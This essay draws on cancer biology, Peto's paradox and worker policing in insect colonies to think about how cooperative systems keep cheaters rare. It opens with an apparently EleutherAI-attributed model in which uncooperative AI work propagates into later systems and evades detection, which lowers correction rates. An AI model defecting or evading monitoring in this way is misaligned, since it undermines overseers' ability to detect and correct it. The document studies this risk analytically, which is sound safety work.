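Some simplified arithmetic shows why the uncooperative share of AI work rises. The model starts with 500 units of human work for every 100 of AI work, and five of the AI units are uncooperative. The other 595 units produce about 37 units of uncooperative work, and the original five reproduce themselves, which makes 42. Correcting 28 percent of these leaves 30 out of 600, so the share stays at 5 percent. If AI labour grows until human labour hardly matters, then of every 100 units, 95 produce about six uncooperative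 units and five reproduce themselves. The same correction leaves about eight out of 100, so the share begins to climb.

If the correction rate stayed at 28 percent, the result of this arithmetic would level off at about 14 percent. The full model goes higher mainly because uncooperative systems also work on avoiding detection, which lowers the correction rate. Selection does not drive the increase, because correction puts uncooperative work at a disadvantage, as inspections did for the defectors that left fewer than one successor each. Uncooperative work still increases because the supply of new uncooperative work is very large.

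The result depends heavily on guessed values. The uncooperative share would stay below 10 percent if leakage were half as large, if uncooperative work reproduced itself about 30 percent less well, or if developers tripled their monitoring effort. In simulations that sampled a range of values, the share stayed below 10 percent in 35 percent of runs. These simulations varied uncooperative work's relative ability to reproduce itself from 0.85 to 1.35, so more of the range gave it an advantage than a disadvantage.

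The most doubtful step is treating all misbehaviour as if later systems inherited it. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true today, but assumes it because it expects such inheritance to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were inherited, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5 percent, so most of the predicted problem depends on the fraction inherited, which nobody has measured.

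The model's predictions may also be too optimistic, because it holds each side's ability to reproduce constant. Spiegelman's RNA and Ray's parasites both became better at getting copied as selection went on, and EleutherAI notes that the same could happen here. If some uncooperative work is better at reproducing than the rest, it will make up more of the total each generation, and the average ability will rise. A model with several grades of uncooperative work could represent this, but it would need a separate reproduction rate for each grade.

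## Why do bodies made of nearly identical cells get cancer?

In Tierra, programs competed with their neighbours from the start. The cells of an animal's body should compete much less, because they all descend from one fertilised egg and begin with the same genes. W. D. Hamilton's theory of why animals help their relatives makes this precise. A gene that makes its carrier help others can spread if

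r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the probability that the recipient inherited the same gene from a common ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

Suppose a cell gives up two descendants so that another cell can have three more. Selection favours this among clones, because 1 × 3 is greater than 2, but not among siblings, because 0.5 × 3 is only 1.5. Most cells in an animal, such as liver cells, leave no descendants in the next generation, and only the animal's eggs or sperm can pass on the genes they carry. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that such sterile cells could evolve because they are so closely related to the cells that reproduce. By this reasoning, a body should have almost no internal conflict, yet nearly all kinds of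 vertebrates get cancer.

Relatedness has to be measured at the gene that controls the behaviour, because an average over all genes can be misleading. Two cells can match at billions of letters of DNA and still differ at the one that determines which of them leaves more descendants. When a mutation first disables a limit on cell division, no other cell in the body carries it, so r at that gene is 0. If the mutant held back, it would help only cells without the mutation, so r × b would be 0 and couldn't exceed any cost of holding back.

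Hamilton's rule explains why animals evolved cells that limit their own division. But a mutation that removes the limit can still spread within one body, because Lewontin's three conditions hold there. The mutant differs from its neighbours, leaves more descendants and passes the difference on whenever it divides. Howe and colleagues describe a similar case in *Pseudomonas* bacteria, which release molecules that collect iron for every cell nearby. In long-lasting lung infections, mutants that stop making these molecules spread rapidly, because they save the energy needed to make them and still use the iron.

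### From a first mutation to a spreading tumour

*Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of how mutations affect the cells that carry them, analysed cells from the mouths of 1,042 people. It found that most protein-changing mutations accumulated as if they had no effect on the cell's survival. Selection clearly removed mutations from only a few genes, including some that cells need to survive. This suggests that most mutations make little difference to the cell, whereas Howe and colleagues expected most to harm it and so to disappear. Cells therefore collect many differences over a lifetime, and a few of these help the cell multiply.

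The lining of the oesophagus, the tube from the throat to the stomach, shows how such a mutation spreads. New cells come from dividing cells in the bottom layer. A division can produce two more dividing cells, two cells that mature and eventually fall off the surface, or one of each. In healthy tissue the odds are balanced, so each dividing cell leaves one dividing successor on average. If a mutation raised this average to 1.02, the number of dividing cells carrying it would double about every 35 rounds of division.

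*NOTCH1*, which helps control when cells mature, is the most commonly mutated gene among those under selection in the lining of the oesophagus. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023), in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium*, deleted the mouse version of the gene from scattered cells. The mutants divided no faster than their neighbours, but more of their daughter cells kept dividing instead of maturing. Mutants that had lost both copies of the gene also caused normal cells at their edges to mature and leave the bottom layer sooner, which made room for more mutants.

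The mutant and its descendants form a clone, and as the clone grows, its cells have more chances to lose a second restraint. One common loss is *TP53*, whose protein stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing or triggers their death. Without it, a cell can survive damage that would otherwise have ended its lineage. The proteins made by *RB1* and *CDKN2A* hold back cell division, and the one made by *PTEN* restrains a growth signal. Some mutations instead increase a gene's activity, such as those in *PIK3CA* that can strengthen the same growth signal.

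Whether a mutation helps a cell can depend on which other mutations the cell already has. Lawson and colleagues found that losing *CDKN2A*, *PTEN* or *RB1* gave cells in the normal mouth little or no advantage, although these losses are common in head and neck cancers. The same was true of *HLA-A* and *B2M*, which help cells display protein fragments to the immune system. Losing them may be useful only once a tumour is abnormal enough for immune cells to attack it.

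A growing tumour also needs oxygen and nutrients, and some of its cells release signals that make blood vessels grow towards it. It becomes a cancer in the strict sense when its cells break through the membrane beneath their tissue or settle elsewhere in the body. Cells that spread to other organs often loosen their attachments to their neighbours, enter the blood and start new tumours where they can survive. Selection continues in those organs, favouring cells that tolerate oxidative damage in the lungs, for instance, and cells that cope with little oxygen in the liver.

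### Five kinds of cooperation that cancer breaks

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) groups the cooperation a body needs into five "foundations", and cancer cells can cheat on any of them.

| Foundation | What healthy cells do | How cancer cells cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on proliferation | Most stop dividing unless the body needs new cells | They keep dividing |
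| Controlled cell death | Damaged, infected or surplus cells kill themselves | They survive when they should die |
| Division of labour | Cells mature into types that do particular jobs | They stay immature or lose their specialisation |
| Resource allocation | Cells share oxygen and nutrients through transport systems such as blood vessels | They attract extra blood vessels and use more than their share |
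| Care of the shared environment | Cells clear waste and maintain the protein scaffolding around them | They break down the scaffolding, which lets them invade other tissue |

Aktipis and colleagues define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater a fitness advantage. A cell can cheat in this sense without a strategy, just as an AI instance can defect without intending to. The researchers looked for such cheating in animals, plants, fungi and algae, and found failures in the division of labour in every form of multicellular life. One example is a tumour of immature pigment cells in brittle stars, relatives of starfish. The standard list of cancer's hallmarks did not include failures in the division of labour.

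The survey provides stronger evidence that abnormal growths are widespread than that all five kinds of cheating are widespread. Many of the reports are old and describe only a few animals, and Aktipis and colleagues often had to infer the cheating from a growth's appearance. A lump of extra cells, for example, could mean that cells divided too often, died too rarely or both.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

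Mutant cells spread within healthy people far more often than cancer rates suggest. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) tested 844 small samples of oesophagus lining from nine dead organ donors, aged 20 to 75, for mutations in 74 cancer genes. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80 percent of cells had *NOTCH1* mutations, compared with only 1 to 6 percent in the three donors under 40. *TP53* mutations were in 2 to 37 percent of the middle-aged and older donors' cells. The tissue looked normal under the microscope.

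A clone can also become large by luck, so the researchers had to test whether selection was responsible. Some mutations change a gene's protein and others leave it the same. If changing the protein made no difference to the cell, both kinds would appear in detectable clones as often as their mutation rates predict. Mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected across the 74 genes, which implies that selection had enlarged about 88 percent of the clones carrying them. The team found evidence of selection for mutations in 14 genes. They estimated that 3,915 mutations in about 17 square centimetres of tissue had helped their clones grow, about as many such mutations as researchers find by sequencing more than 1,000 cancers.

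Other tissues have fewer mutant cells, but still many. Martincorena's review *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (2019) reports that one in four cells in the sun-exposed skin of middle-aged people carries a cancer-gene mutation that selection has favoured. Lawson and colleagues put the figure at 10 to 20 percent in the mouths of older people. *The somatic mutation landscape of normal gastric epithelium* (2025) reports that mutant clones cover about 8 percent of the stomach lining by age 60.

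Most of these clones never become cancer, partly because a cell usually needs several such mutations and most cells have one or none. The clones are also small, which limits how many cells can acquire the next mutation. Abby and colleagues modelled their growth as a competition for space, in which a clone expands while normal cells surround it but loses its advantage where it meets equally fit mutants. Normal tissues also have far fewer of the large chromosome changes typical of cancers, and Martincorena suggests that these changes may be a slow step in the development of many tumours.

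Some successful mutations may even make cancer less likely. *NOTCH1* mutations occur in only about 10 percent of cancers of the main type that grows from this lining. If half of the normal cells have the mutation, a cell with it is only about a ninth as likely to start a cancer as a cell without it. By contrast, if 10 percent of normal cells and 90 percent of cancers have a *TP53* mutation, a cell with the mutation is about 80 times as likely to start a cancer as a cell without it. The true figure could be lower, because some tumours may acquire the mutation after they have begun to grow.

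Experiments in mice support the idea that *NOTCH1* mutants are relatively safe. Abby and colleagues found that deleting the gene or blocking its protein with an antibody reduced tumour growth. The result may not apply to every tissue, since Lawson and colleagues concluded that *NOTCH1* mutants in the mouth were about as likely as other cells to become cancerous. Mutant clones may also remove young tumours by competing with them. *The Molecular Characterization of Genetic Abnormalities in Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2023) describes mouse experiments in which competition eliminated most newly formed oesophageal tumours. Whether a tumour survived depended partly on the mutations in nearby normal tissue.

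A variant can therefore take over most of a tissue without seriously harming the body. *NOTCH1* mutants have a selective advantage, but where they keep the lining working and reduce the risk of cancer, they are not cheaters in the sense of multiplying at their group's expense. Other clones may do harm slowly. Martincorena suggests that the spread of mutant cells might impair tissues and contribute to ageing, but this is still a hypothesis.

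### Why most cancers have to start again

An ordinary cancer dies with the animal it grows in. Its cells can't enter another body, and they leave no eggs or sperm, so they can't pass on the mutations that helped them spread. Each new cancer starts from a normal cell and has to acquire its own mutations. Cancers in different people resemble one another because they arise by breaking similar defences, even though they share no cancerous ancestor.

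The lineage also has little time to adapt. Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* that it has at best a few decades, or hundreds to a few thousand cell generations. Conditions inside a tumour also keep changing, so selection doesn't keep pushing in one direction. The lineage can still evolve simple adaptations, such as surviving in a new organ, but probably not the complex ones that Yudkowsky thought required many rounds of selection. The body's defences pass to offspring through eggs and sperm, so they can improve over millions of years.

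Howe and colleagues call cancer cells "short-sighted" cheats and conclude that they differ fundamentally from cheats such as worker bees that lay their own eggs, because cancer cells have no reproductive future. Aktipis and colleagues would still call cancer cells cheaters, because their definition requires only an advantage at the level of cells. The disagreement is mostly about words, but the difference is important because a cheater that can reach a new group has far more time to adapt.

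Some mutations do reach the next generation because they arise in the cells that make sperm. Howe and colleagues describe mutations that help these cells multiply and so become more common in the sperm of older fathers. A child who inherits one has it in every cell and may have a developmental disorder. The mutation can outlast the father, but it will be passed on again only if the child it harms goes on to have children.

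### Cancers that move between animals

A few cancers outlive their hosts by spreading to other animals. Living cancer cells pass between dogs during mating and between Tasmanian devils through bites to the face. The cells descend from a tumour that began in another animal, not from the recipient's own cells turned cancerous by a virus. The dog cancer has survived this way for thousands of years.

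Softshell clams also get such a cancer, a disease resembling leukaemia. Aktipis and colleagues report that it can affect up to 95 percent of some populations in autumn, compared with around 10 percent the rest of the year.

A cancer that moves to new hosts can keep the adaptations it has acquired. Cells that evade a host's immune system are more likely to establish themselves, and their descendants can get better at it in the next host. According to Howe and colleagues, transmissible cancers have adaptations for avoiding their hosts' defences. But a lineage that kills each host before infecting another will die out.

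Most cancers remain confined to one body. The rare transmissible cancers show that this confinement, not any property shared by all cancer cells, prevents cheaters from improving over many generations.

### Do cancer cells cooperate with one another?

Capp and colleagues review evidence that cancer cells often help one another, which is surprising if they spread by abandoning cooperation. In one breast cancer model, a tumour grew fully only when it contained two kinds of cells, one of which depended on a growth signal released by the other. In a mouse model of lung cancer, two kinds of cells spread to other organs only when they were together.

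Biologists disagree about whether cancer cells cooperate. Robert Axelrod and colleagues proposed that much of the apparent cooperation is "by-product mutualism", in which cells benefit from what other cells do for themselves. For example, a cell that attracts a blood vessel gets more oxygen, and so do its neighbours. Capp and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a behaviour counts as cooperation only if it evolved at least partly because it benefits others. Finding that two kinds of cells grow better together doesn't show that their behaviour evolved for that reason.

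Hamilton's rule offers another explanation. Tumour cells usually descend from one mutant and tend to stay near their relatives, so a cell that uses its own resources to make a growth signal may mostly help cells with the same mutation. This should work best in young tumours, before further mutations make neighbours less alike. Capp and colleagues also propose a "greenbeard" effect, in which a visible marker lets cells that have it help one another even if otherwise unrelated. Their main example is the surface protein CD44. Breast cancer cells that display it stick together in the blood and form new tumours more easily, while single cells without it die within two or three days.

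The CD44 experiments show that clustering helps these cells survive, but Capp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this is a greenbeard effect. Their most plausible suggestion is that cancer cells still have the genes that healthy cells use to stick together, exchange signals and build blood vessels, and can cooperate by switching them on. This would explain how elaborate cooperation could appear within a few decades, even though evolving it from nothing would probably take much longer.

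When tumour cells cooperate, new cheaters can exploit them. If some cells use resources to produce a growth signal, others can benefit from it without making any, and Capp and colleagues note that these cheaters might even drive the cooperating cells to extinction. Some researchers have proposed treating cancer by adding engineered cells that exploit the tumour in this way. Tumours often still grow large, perhaps because the signals take few resources to make or because cells that exploit their neighbours in one way help them in another.

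## How do animal bodies keep cheating cells rare?

Mutant clones are common in healthy tissue, but most never do much harm. About 39 percent of Americans are diagnosed with cancer in their lifetime, according to federal statistics quoted by the American Association for Cancer Research. An adult has roughly 30 trillion cells, and one is enough to start a tumour, so the risk per cell is tiny.

A body can reduce the number of mutant cells that arise. It can keep a mutation from passing to later cells or later bodies. It can also reduce a mutant's advantage over its neighbours, or its chance of survival. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, argues that every large cooperative system needs several overlapping layers of checks, even if its members are genetically almost identical.

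### Starting each body from one cell

Almost every animal begins as a single fertilised egg. Biologists call such a stage a bottleneck, because a whole group regrows from one or a few members. Suppose a tenth of a parent's cells are cheaters. If each offspring grew from a random clump of 1,000 parental cells, it would start with about 100 cheaters, which would multiply at the other cells' expense. When each offspring grows from one cell instead, nine in ten start with no cheaters and the rest consist entirely of cheaters. A body whose cells all ignore the limits on division can't develop, so that lineage of cheaters ends.

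The bottleneck therefore stops cheating from passing from one body to the next, but it does nothing about mutants that arise later. Growing 30 trillion cells takes about 30 trillion divisions. With roughly one uncorrected error per new cell and 12.8 billion letters to copy, each letter of DNA would be miscopied more than 2,000 times while the body grew.

Mutations early in development reach the most cells, since a mutation in one cell of a four-cell embryo may end up in a quarter of the body. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023) found fewer cancers in species with long pregnancies. Compton, Harris and colleagues suggest that slower, more tightly controlled growth may prevent some of these mutations.

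### Separating the germline

In mammals, a small group of cells becomes the germline within the first few weeks of development. Only these cells can produce eggs or sperm, and all the others belong to the soma. Offspring don't inherit mutations that arise in the soma, so most cancers have to start again in each animal. This separation doesn't protect an animal that already has a tumour.

It also reduces the number of mutations passed to children. A human egg is only about two dozen divisions away from the fertilised egg that produced the mother, whereas a line of cells in the gut may divide thousands of times in a lifetime.

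Plants and many simple animals lack this early separation. The growing tips of a tree make leaves, wood and flowers, so a mutation in a tip can reach the seeds. Sponges and corals make eggs and sperm from cells that also build the body. In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, neighbouring colonies can fuse, and stem cells from one colony sometimes take over the other's production of eggs and sperm. Colonies fuse only if they share a variant of a particular gene, which usually means they are relatives. Because relatives share genes, the winning colony's eggs and sperm still pass on copies of some of the losing colony's genes.

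An early germline is therefore useful but not essential. Plants manage without one partly because rigid walls hold their cells in place, so a plant tumour can't spread through the body the way an animal tumour can.

### Tissues that discard most of their mutants

Aktipis and colleagues note that even in tissues that renew constantly, such as skin and the gut lining, the body largely restricts division to stem cells and their near descendants. Stem cells replenish a tissue for years, while their maturing descendants divide a few times, do their job and die. The liver is an exception, because its ordinary cells can divide to repair it.

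In a simplified example, a pit in the gut lining has ten stem cells. When a stem cell divides, one daughter remains a stem cell and the other starts to mature. The maturing cell goes through eight rounds of division to produce 256 working cells, which fall off into the gut within about a week.

Producing the 256 cells takes one division by the stem cell and 255 by the maturing cells (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 128). Counting both daughters, those 256 divisions create 512 new cells, only one of which is a stem cell. A new mutation therefore has about one chance in 512 of landing in a cell whose descendants will last. Mutations in the other cells are lost when the tissue sheds them within days. With two more rounds of maturing divisions, each stem-cell division would supply 1,024 working cells, so the stem cells would need to divide only a quarter as often.

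Keeping stem cells in small groups also weakens selection among them. If one of the ten stem cells in a pit acquires a mutation that doesn't affect its fitness, its descendants have a 10 percent chance of replacing the other nine by luck. In a standard model, a selective advantage of 0.1 raises that chance to about 15 percent, so luck still matters more than fitness. The winning lineage then fills one pit, and it can spread further only if the pit divides. The oesophagus has no pits, which may be one reason mutant clones can cover so much of it.

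The hierarchy is weakest against mutations that stop cells from maturing, because such a mutation can let any of the 511 short-lived cells start a lasting lineage. A tissue that depends on maturation to remove mutants therefore needs other defences against cells that don't mature.

### Limits on cell division

Chromosomes end in telomeres, repetitive stretches of DNA that shorten when a cell divides. The enzyme telomerase rebuilds telomeres, but most human body cells make too little of it to prevent the shortening. Human connective-tissue cells grown in a dish stop dividing after about 50 doublings.

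The limit caps the number of rounds over which a mutant's advantage can accumulate. A mutant that leaves an average of 1.02 dividing successors per round, like the one in the oesophagus example, would have only 2.7 after 50 rounds. A mutant that doubled every round would have about a thousand trillion, more than all the cells in the body. So the limit stops slow lineages much better than fast ones, unless the fast ones have already used up most of their divisions. Most human cancers get past the limit by switching telomerase back on.

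Small rodents such as mice keep telomerase active in their bodies, but species heavier than 10 kilograms repress it (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*). This suggests that limiting how many times cells can divide becomes worthwhile once a body contains enough of them.

Many cells also stop dividing when they touch their neighbours. The cells of naked mole rats are unusually sensitive to contact. Aktipis and colleagues counted more than 380 post-mortem examinations of laboratory naked mole rats, none of which revealed cancer, although pathologists have since found a few cancers in zoo animals.

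### Repair, cell death and immune attack

DNA repair reduces the number of mutations, including those caused by damage between cell divisions. Because a cancer usually needs several mutations, a modest improvement in repair can have a large effect. If a cancer needs three mutations and the mutation rate halves, cells with all three become eight times rarer.

The protein p53, encoded by the gene *TP53*, makes damaged cells less likely to survive. Cells constantly make p53 and normally destroy it almost at once. When DNA breaks, cells destroy p53 more slowly, so it builds up and switches on genes that pause division. If the damage is severe or persists, p53 can make the cell stop dividing permanently or kill itself. Unusual growth can trigger the same responses, so a mutation that only makes a cell divide faster may end that cell's lineage. People who inherit one faulty copy of *TP53* usually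 get cancer, often while young.

Immune cells kill some of the mutants that p53 has missed. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and T cells kill those whose fragments look foreign, as some mutated proteins do. Other immune cells attack cells that have stopped displaying fragments. People who take drugs to suppress their immune systems after an organ transplant get cancer roughly two to four times as often as other people, but viruses cause part of that excess, so the comparison overstates how well immune cells control ordinary mutants. Aktipis and colleagues also note that tumours often benefit from the immune response, because inflammation can help them grow.

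### Peto's paradox

In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that large, long-lived animals don't seem to get far more cancer than small ones, although they should if every cell carries some risk of becoming cancerous. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) explains that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live more than 30 times as long, yet their risk of cancer is not markedly different.

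Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, shows how steep the expected rise is. If each of C cells has a chance p of becoming malignant, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^C

If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming cancerous, an animal with 10,000 cells has a 1 percent chance of cancer. The chance is 63 percent with a million cells and 95 percent with three million.

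A longer life should make the difference far greater. Peto approximated cancer risk as proportional to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan, because many cancers need about six mutations (Lynch 2025, *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*). A human's risk would then be about 700 billion times a mouse's (1,000 × 30⁶).

Lynch also compares elephants with rock hyraxes, their small relatives, since about 4.5 percent of each get cancer. Using his figures for weight and lifespan, an elephant must be about 1.4 million times less susceptible than the formula predicts from a hyrax. (Lynch gives 13 million, because he divides 4,800 kilograms by 3.6 and gets 13,333 instead of 1,333.)

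### Fewer mutations, more cell death

Much of this gap disappears if cells in long-lived animals mutate more slowly. Alex Cagan and colleagues sequenced DNA from 208 pits in the colon linings of 56 animals from 16 mammal species. Cells from longer-lived species gained fewer mutations per year. *From mice to humans*, a review of gut biology, describes the total number of mutations at the end of life as remarkably similar across species. According to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, these totals varied only threefold across mammals whose body mass varied 40,000-fold.

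Peto's formula uses the mutation rate multiplied by time. If human cells mutate 30 times more slowly than mouse cells, the factor of 30⁶ for lifespan cancels out, leaving only the factor of 1,000 for body size. One additional safeguard could cancel that too, if it failed in only one cell in a thousand over a lifetime.

The finding is a correlation in one tissue, and it doesn't show that lower mutation rates evolved to prevent cancer. Compton, Harris and colleagues found more tumours in species with higher mutation rates among the nine of Cagan's species for which they had tumour records, but the trend was not statistically significant for malignant tumours alone. Some of the protection may also be a by-product of size. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* points out that large animals use less energy per cell, so their cells produce fewer DNA-damaging chemicals.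 Under the usual scaling rule, an animal 1,000 times heavier than another uses about 5.6 times less energy per gram.

Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while humans inherit one from each parent. The extra copies make damaged cells more likely to kill themselves, according to *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies*. But when Compton, Harris and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to DNA damage, the species whose cells responded more strongly did not have significantly fewer tumours.

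Records of cancer in elephants are hard to interpret. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found tumours, benign or malignant, in about 41 percent of Asian elephants, but one found malignant tumours in 0.4 percent and the other in 14.6 percent. The evidence that elephant cells respond strongly to damage is better than the evidence that elephants rarely get cancer.

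The bowhead whale, which may live for more than 200 years, seems to rely on DNA repair. *Insights into a long life without cancer*, a commentary on a 2025 study by Firsanov and colleagues, reports that whale cells needed fewer cancer-causing mutations than human cells to turn malignant, although the researchers had expected them to need more. However, whale cells were better at repairing breaks through both strands of DNA, and whale tumours contained fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours. This suggests that whales avoid cancer by producing fewer mutant cells, though experiments on skin and lung cells can't show how often living whales get the disease.

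### Does the paradox exist?

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether larger species get more cancer. Their evidence comes mostly from post-mortem examinations of zoo animals. Lynch's overview includes Bulls and colleagues' study of more than 1,000 species. Butler, Baker and colleagues rejected the paradox most strongly, in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (2025). The final version of Compton's study, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), has the most post-mortem records.

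| Study | Post-mortem records | Species | Result for body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincze and colleagues | 11,840 (and survival data on 110,148 animals) | 191 mammals | No significant link with deaths from cancer |
| Bulls and colleagues | 9,631 | 1,060 vertebrates | More cancer in larger amphibians, but no link in other groups |
| *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* | 16,049 | 292 vertebrates | More tumours in larger species, but more malignant ones only after allowing for length of pregnancy |
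| Butler and colleagues | Drawn from Compton's data | 263 vertebrates | More malignant tumours in larger species |
| Dujon and colleagues | Seven existing datasets | Varies by dataset | Small and uncertain effects, in both directions |

Part of the disagreement is about what the paradox claims. Butler and colleagues took it to mean that size and cancer are unrelated, so any increase refutes it. Compton, Vincze and colleagues replied that Peto had expected an enormous increase, so a small one still needs explaining. Simons makes the same objection, and reads Butler's results as a rise in cancer from about 2.5 to 7 percent over a roughly 3,000-fold increase in body mass. If the risk per cell stayed the same, a 100-fold increase in body mass would be enough to raise the rate from 2.5 percent to more than 90 percent.

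Simons and Compton are right about this, and Butler's team also concluded that large birds and mammals get less cancer than their size would suggest. By their estimate, an Asian elephant has the cancer risk expected of an animal a tenth its size, such as a tiger.

Even the small increase may not be real. Most species have only a few dozen post-mortem records. If 10 percent of a species die with cancer, 20 examinations will find no cases about one time in eight. Dujon and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the numbers of examinations among species while keeping the observed cancer rates. In Compton's mammals, the link between mass and malignant tumours was significant in 42 of 50 shuffles. In Vincze's data, larger species instead had slightly fewer cancer deaths. Vincze's records count only cancers that contributed to death, so the two datasets don't measure quite the same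 thing. Dujon and colleagues concluded that the data could neither confirm nor reject the paradox.

Butler's team also argued that lineages whose body size evolved quickly had evolved better defences, and repeated the claim in *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors* (2025). Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, reanalysed the data and found no such link. They called Butler's model deeply flawed because, in their view, it adds a fixed number of tumours for a given body size, no matter how many animals pathologists examined. The type of regression Butler's team used normally multiplies effects instead of adding them, so how strong this criticism is depends on how Butler's team set up the model.

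In their latest study, *Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species*, Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for the defences in DNA by comparing 14,189 genes across 109 species of birds and mammals. In 3,206 genes, the amount of evolutionary change in the protein correlated with how common tumours were, and in 83 percent of these, more change went with fewer tumours. Most of the protective genes seemed to act through body size or related traits, so they may not be specialised defences against cancer. The study also uses the kind of model that Compton's team disputes.

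### What the defences cost

Stronger defences can make animals age faster. In 2002, Lawrence Donehower's group reported that mice with an overactive form of p53 got far fewer tumours but aged early and died sooner. Another group gave mice extra copies of the normal gene, which the cells could still switch off, and these mice resisted tumours without ageing early. The difference suggests that much of the harm comes from p53 acting when it isn't needed.

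Cells that have permanently stopped dividing can also do harm if they stay in the tissue, because they release inflammatory signals that damage their neighbours and sometimes help nearby tumours grow. Telomere length involves a similar trade-off. People born with very short telomeres can run out of working bone marrow stem cells, while people with unusually long ones have a higher risk of some cancers.

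Limits on division weaken tissue repair. Adult heart muscle cells hardly ever divide, and heart cancer is extremely rare. But after a heart attack, the heart replaces most of the lost muscle with scar tissue, which can't contract.

Immune surveillance can lead to autoimmunity, in which immune cells attack healthy tissue. Cancer drugs that remove the restraints on T cells can shrink tumours that other drugs can't, but they often inflame the skin, gut or thyroid.

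A stricter check on cells can kill far more healthy cells than dangerous ones because dangerous cells are so rare. Suppose a trillion cells include 1,000 dangerous ones, and a check kills 99 percent of the dangerous cells and one in 10,000 of the healthy ones. It would kill 990 dangerous cells and about 100 million healthy ones. A tissue that renews itself every week can easily replace that many cells, but a brain can't.

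### Why selection leaves some cancer

Natural selection favours a defence only if it increases the number of offspring animals leave. Suppose a cancer kills 1 percent of animals before they breed. A gene that prevents it raises the average number of offspring by about 1 percent, so the gene will spread even if it reduces fertility by 0.1 percent. If the same cancer strikes only after animals have finished breeding and raising their young, the gene still reduces fertility but saves no offspring, so selection removes it.

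Aktipis argues that bodies suppress cheating cells just strongly enough, and for just long enough, to survive and function until reproductive age. How long that is depends on the other dangers a species faces. Few wild mice live long enough to benefit from defences that would keep them free of cancer for 30 years. Dujon and colleagues add that predators might prevent prey from evolving better defences against cancer if those defences made the prey easier to catch.

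Old age doesn't account for all the cancer that remains. Compton, Harris and colleagues found that most zoo animals that died with tumours had not reached their species' average lifespan. Dujon and colleagues suggest that many of these tumours were harmless, or that captivity exposes animals to risks their defences did not evolve to handle.

Defences can also lag behind changes in body size. Breeders have produced very large dogs in a short time, and cancer deaths rise with the weight of the breed. Compton, Boddy and colleagues predict that defences will also lag in wild species that have recently grown larger, and that species that have shrunk may still have the stronger defences of their larger ancestors.

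## How do insect colonies stop workers from cheating?

Unlike the cells of a body, the members of most ant, bee and wasp colonies are relatives but not clones, so their interests conflict even without mutation. A honeybee worker would pass on more of her genes through her own son than through a son of the queen. Yet when a colony has a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 tries to lay eggs.

The conflict comes from how these insects determine sex. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains that unfertilised eggs develop into males and fertilised eggs develop into females, which become queens or workers. In most species workers can't mate, but many still have working ovaries, so they can have sons but not daughters. A worker who lays eggs usually does less of the colony's work, so the colony raises fewer young.

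### When it pays to remove another worker's eggs

A female has two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, while a male has only one set, from his mother. A worker has a one in two chance of passing any given gene to her son, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. Her relatedness to her brother, the queen's son, is 0.25, because there is a one in two chance that she got the gene from the queen and a one in two chance that the queen also gave it to him.

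A worker's relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen mated with. Since a male has only one set of chromosomes, all his sperm carry the same genes. Two workers with the same father share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from the queen, so their relatedness is 0.75. With different fathers it is only 0.25. If there are n equally successful fathers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/n, and their average relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(2n). A son receives half of his mother's genes, so a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of that:

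r = 1/8 + 1/(4n)

| Fathers | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to the queen's son | Gain from replacing the first with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

When a colony's workers have more than two fathers, a worker gains by eating another worker's egg if the colony then raises a queen's son in its place. Biologists call this behavior worker policing. Each worker would do best if the others spared only her eggs, but the others gain by removing hers too.

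The formula assumes the fathers are equally successful. If one of ten fathers sired 80 percent of the workers and the other nine shared the rest, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son would be about 0.29, and relatedness alone would not favour policing. The queen is related to her own sons by 0.5 and to her workers' sons by 0.25, so she gains from eating workers' eggs however many males she mated with.

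### Experiments on honeybee eggs

In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction on honeybees, whose queens mate with 10 to 20 males. They found that workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers, which could explain why only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

In early experiments on how workers police each other's egg-laying, researchers moved eggs into test cells with forceps, mostly in unrelated colonies. Workers killed about 98 percent of the worker-laid eggs, but also about half of the queen's, which would make policing very wasteful. Later researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6 percent of her eggs in male cells and 4.1 percent in worker cells, and she replaced most of them. The earlier experiments therefore probably made policing look more wasteful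 than it is.

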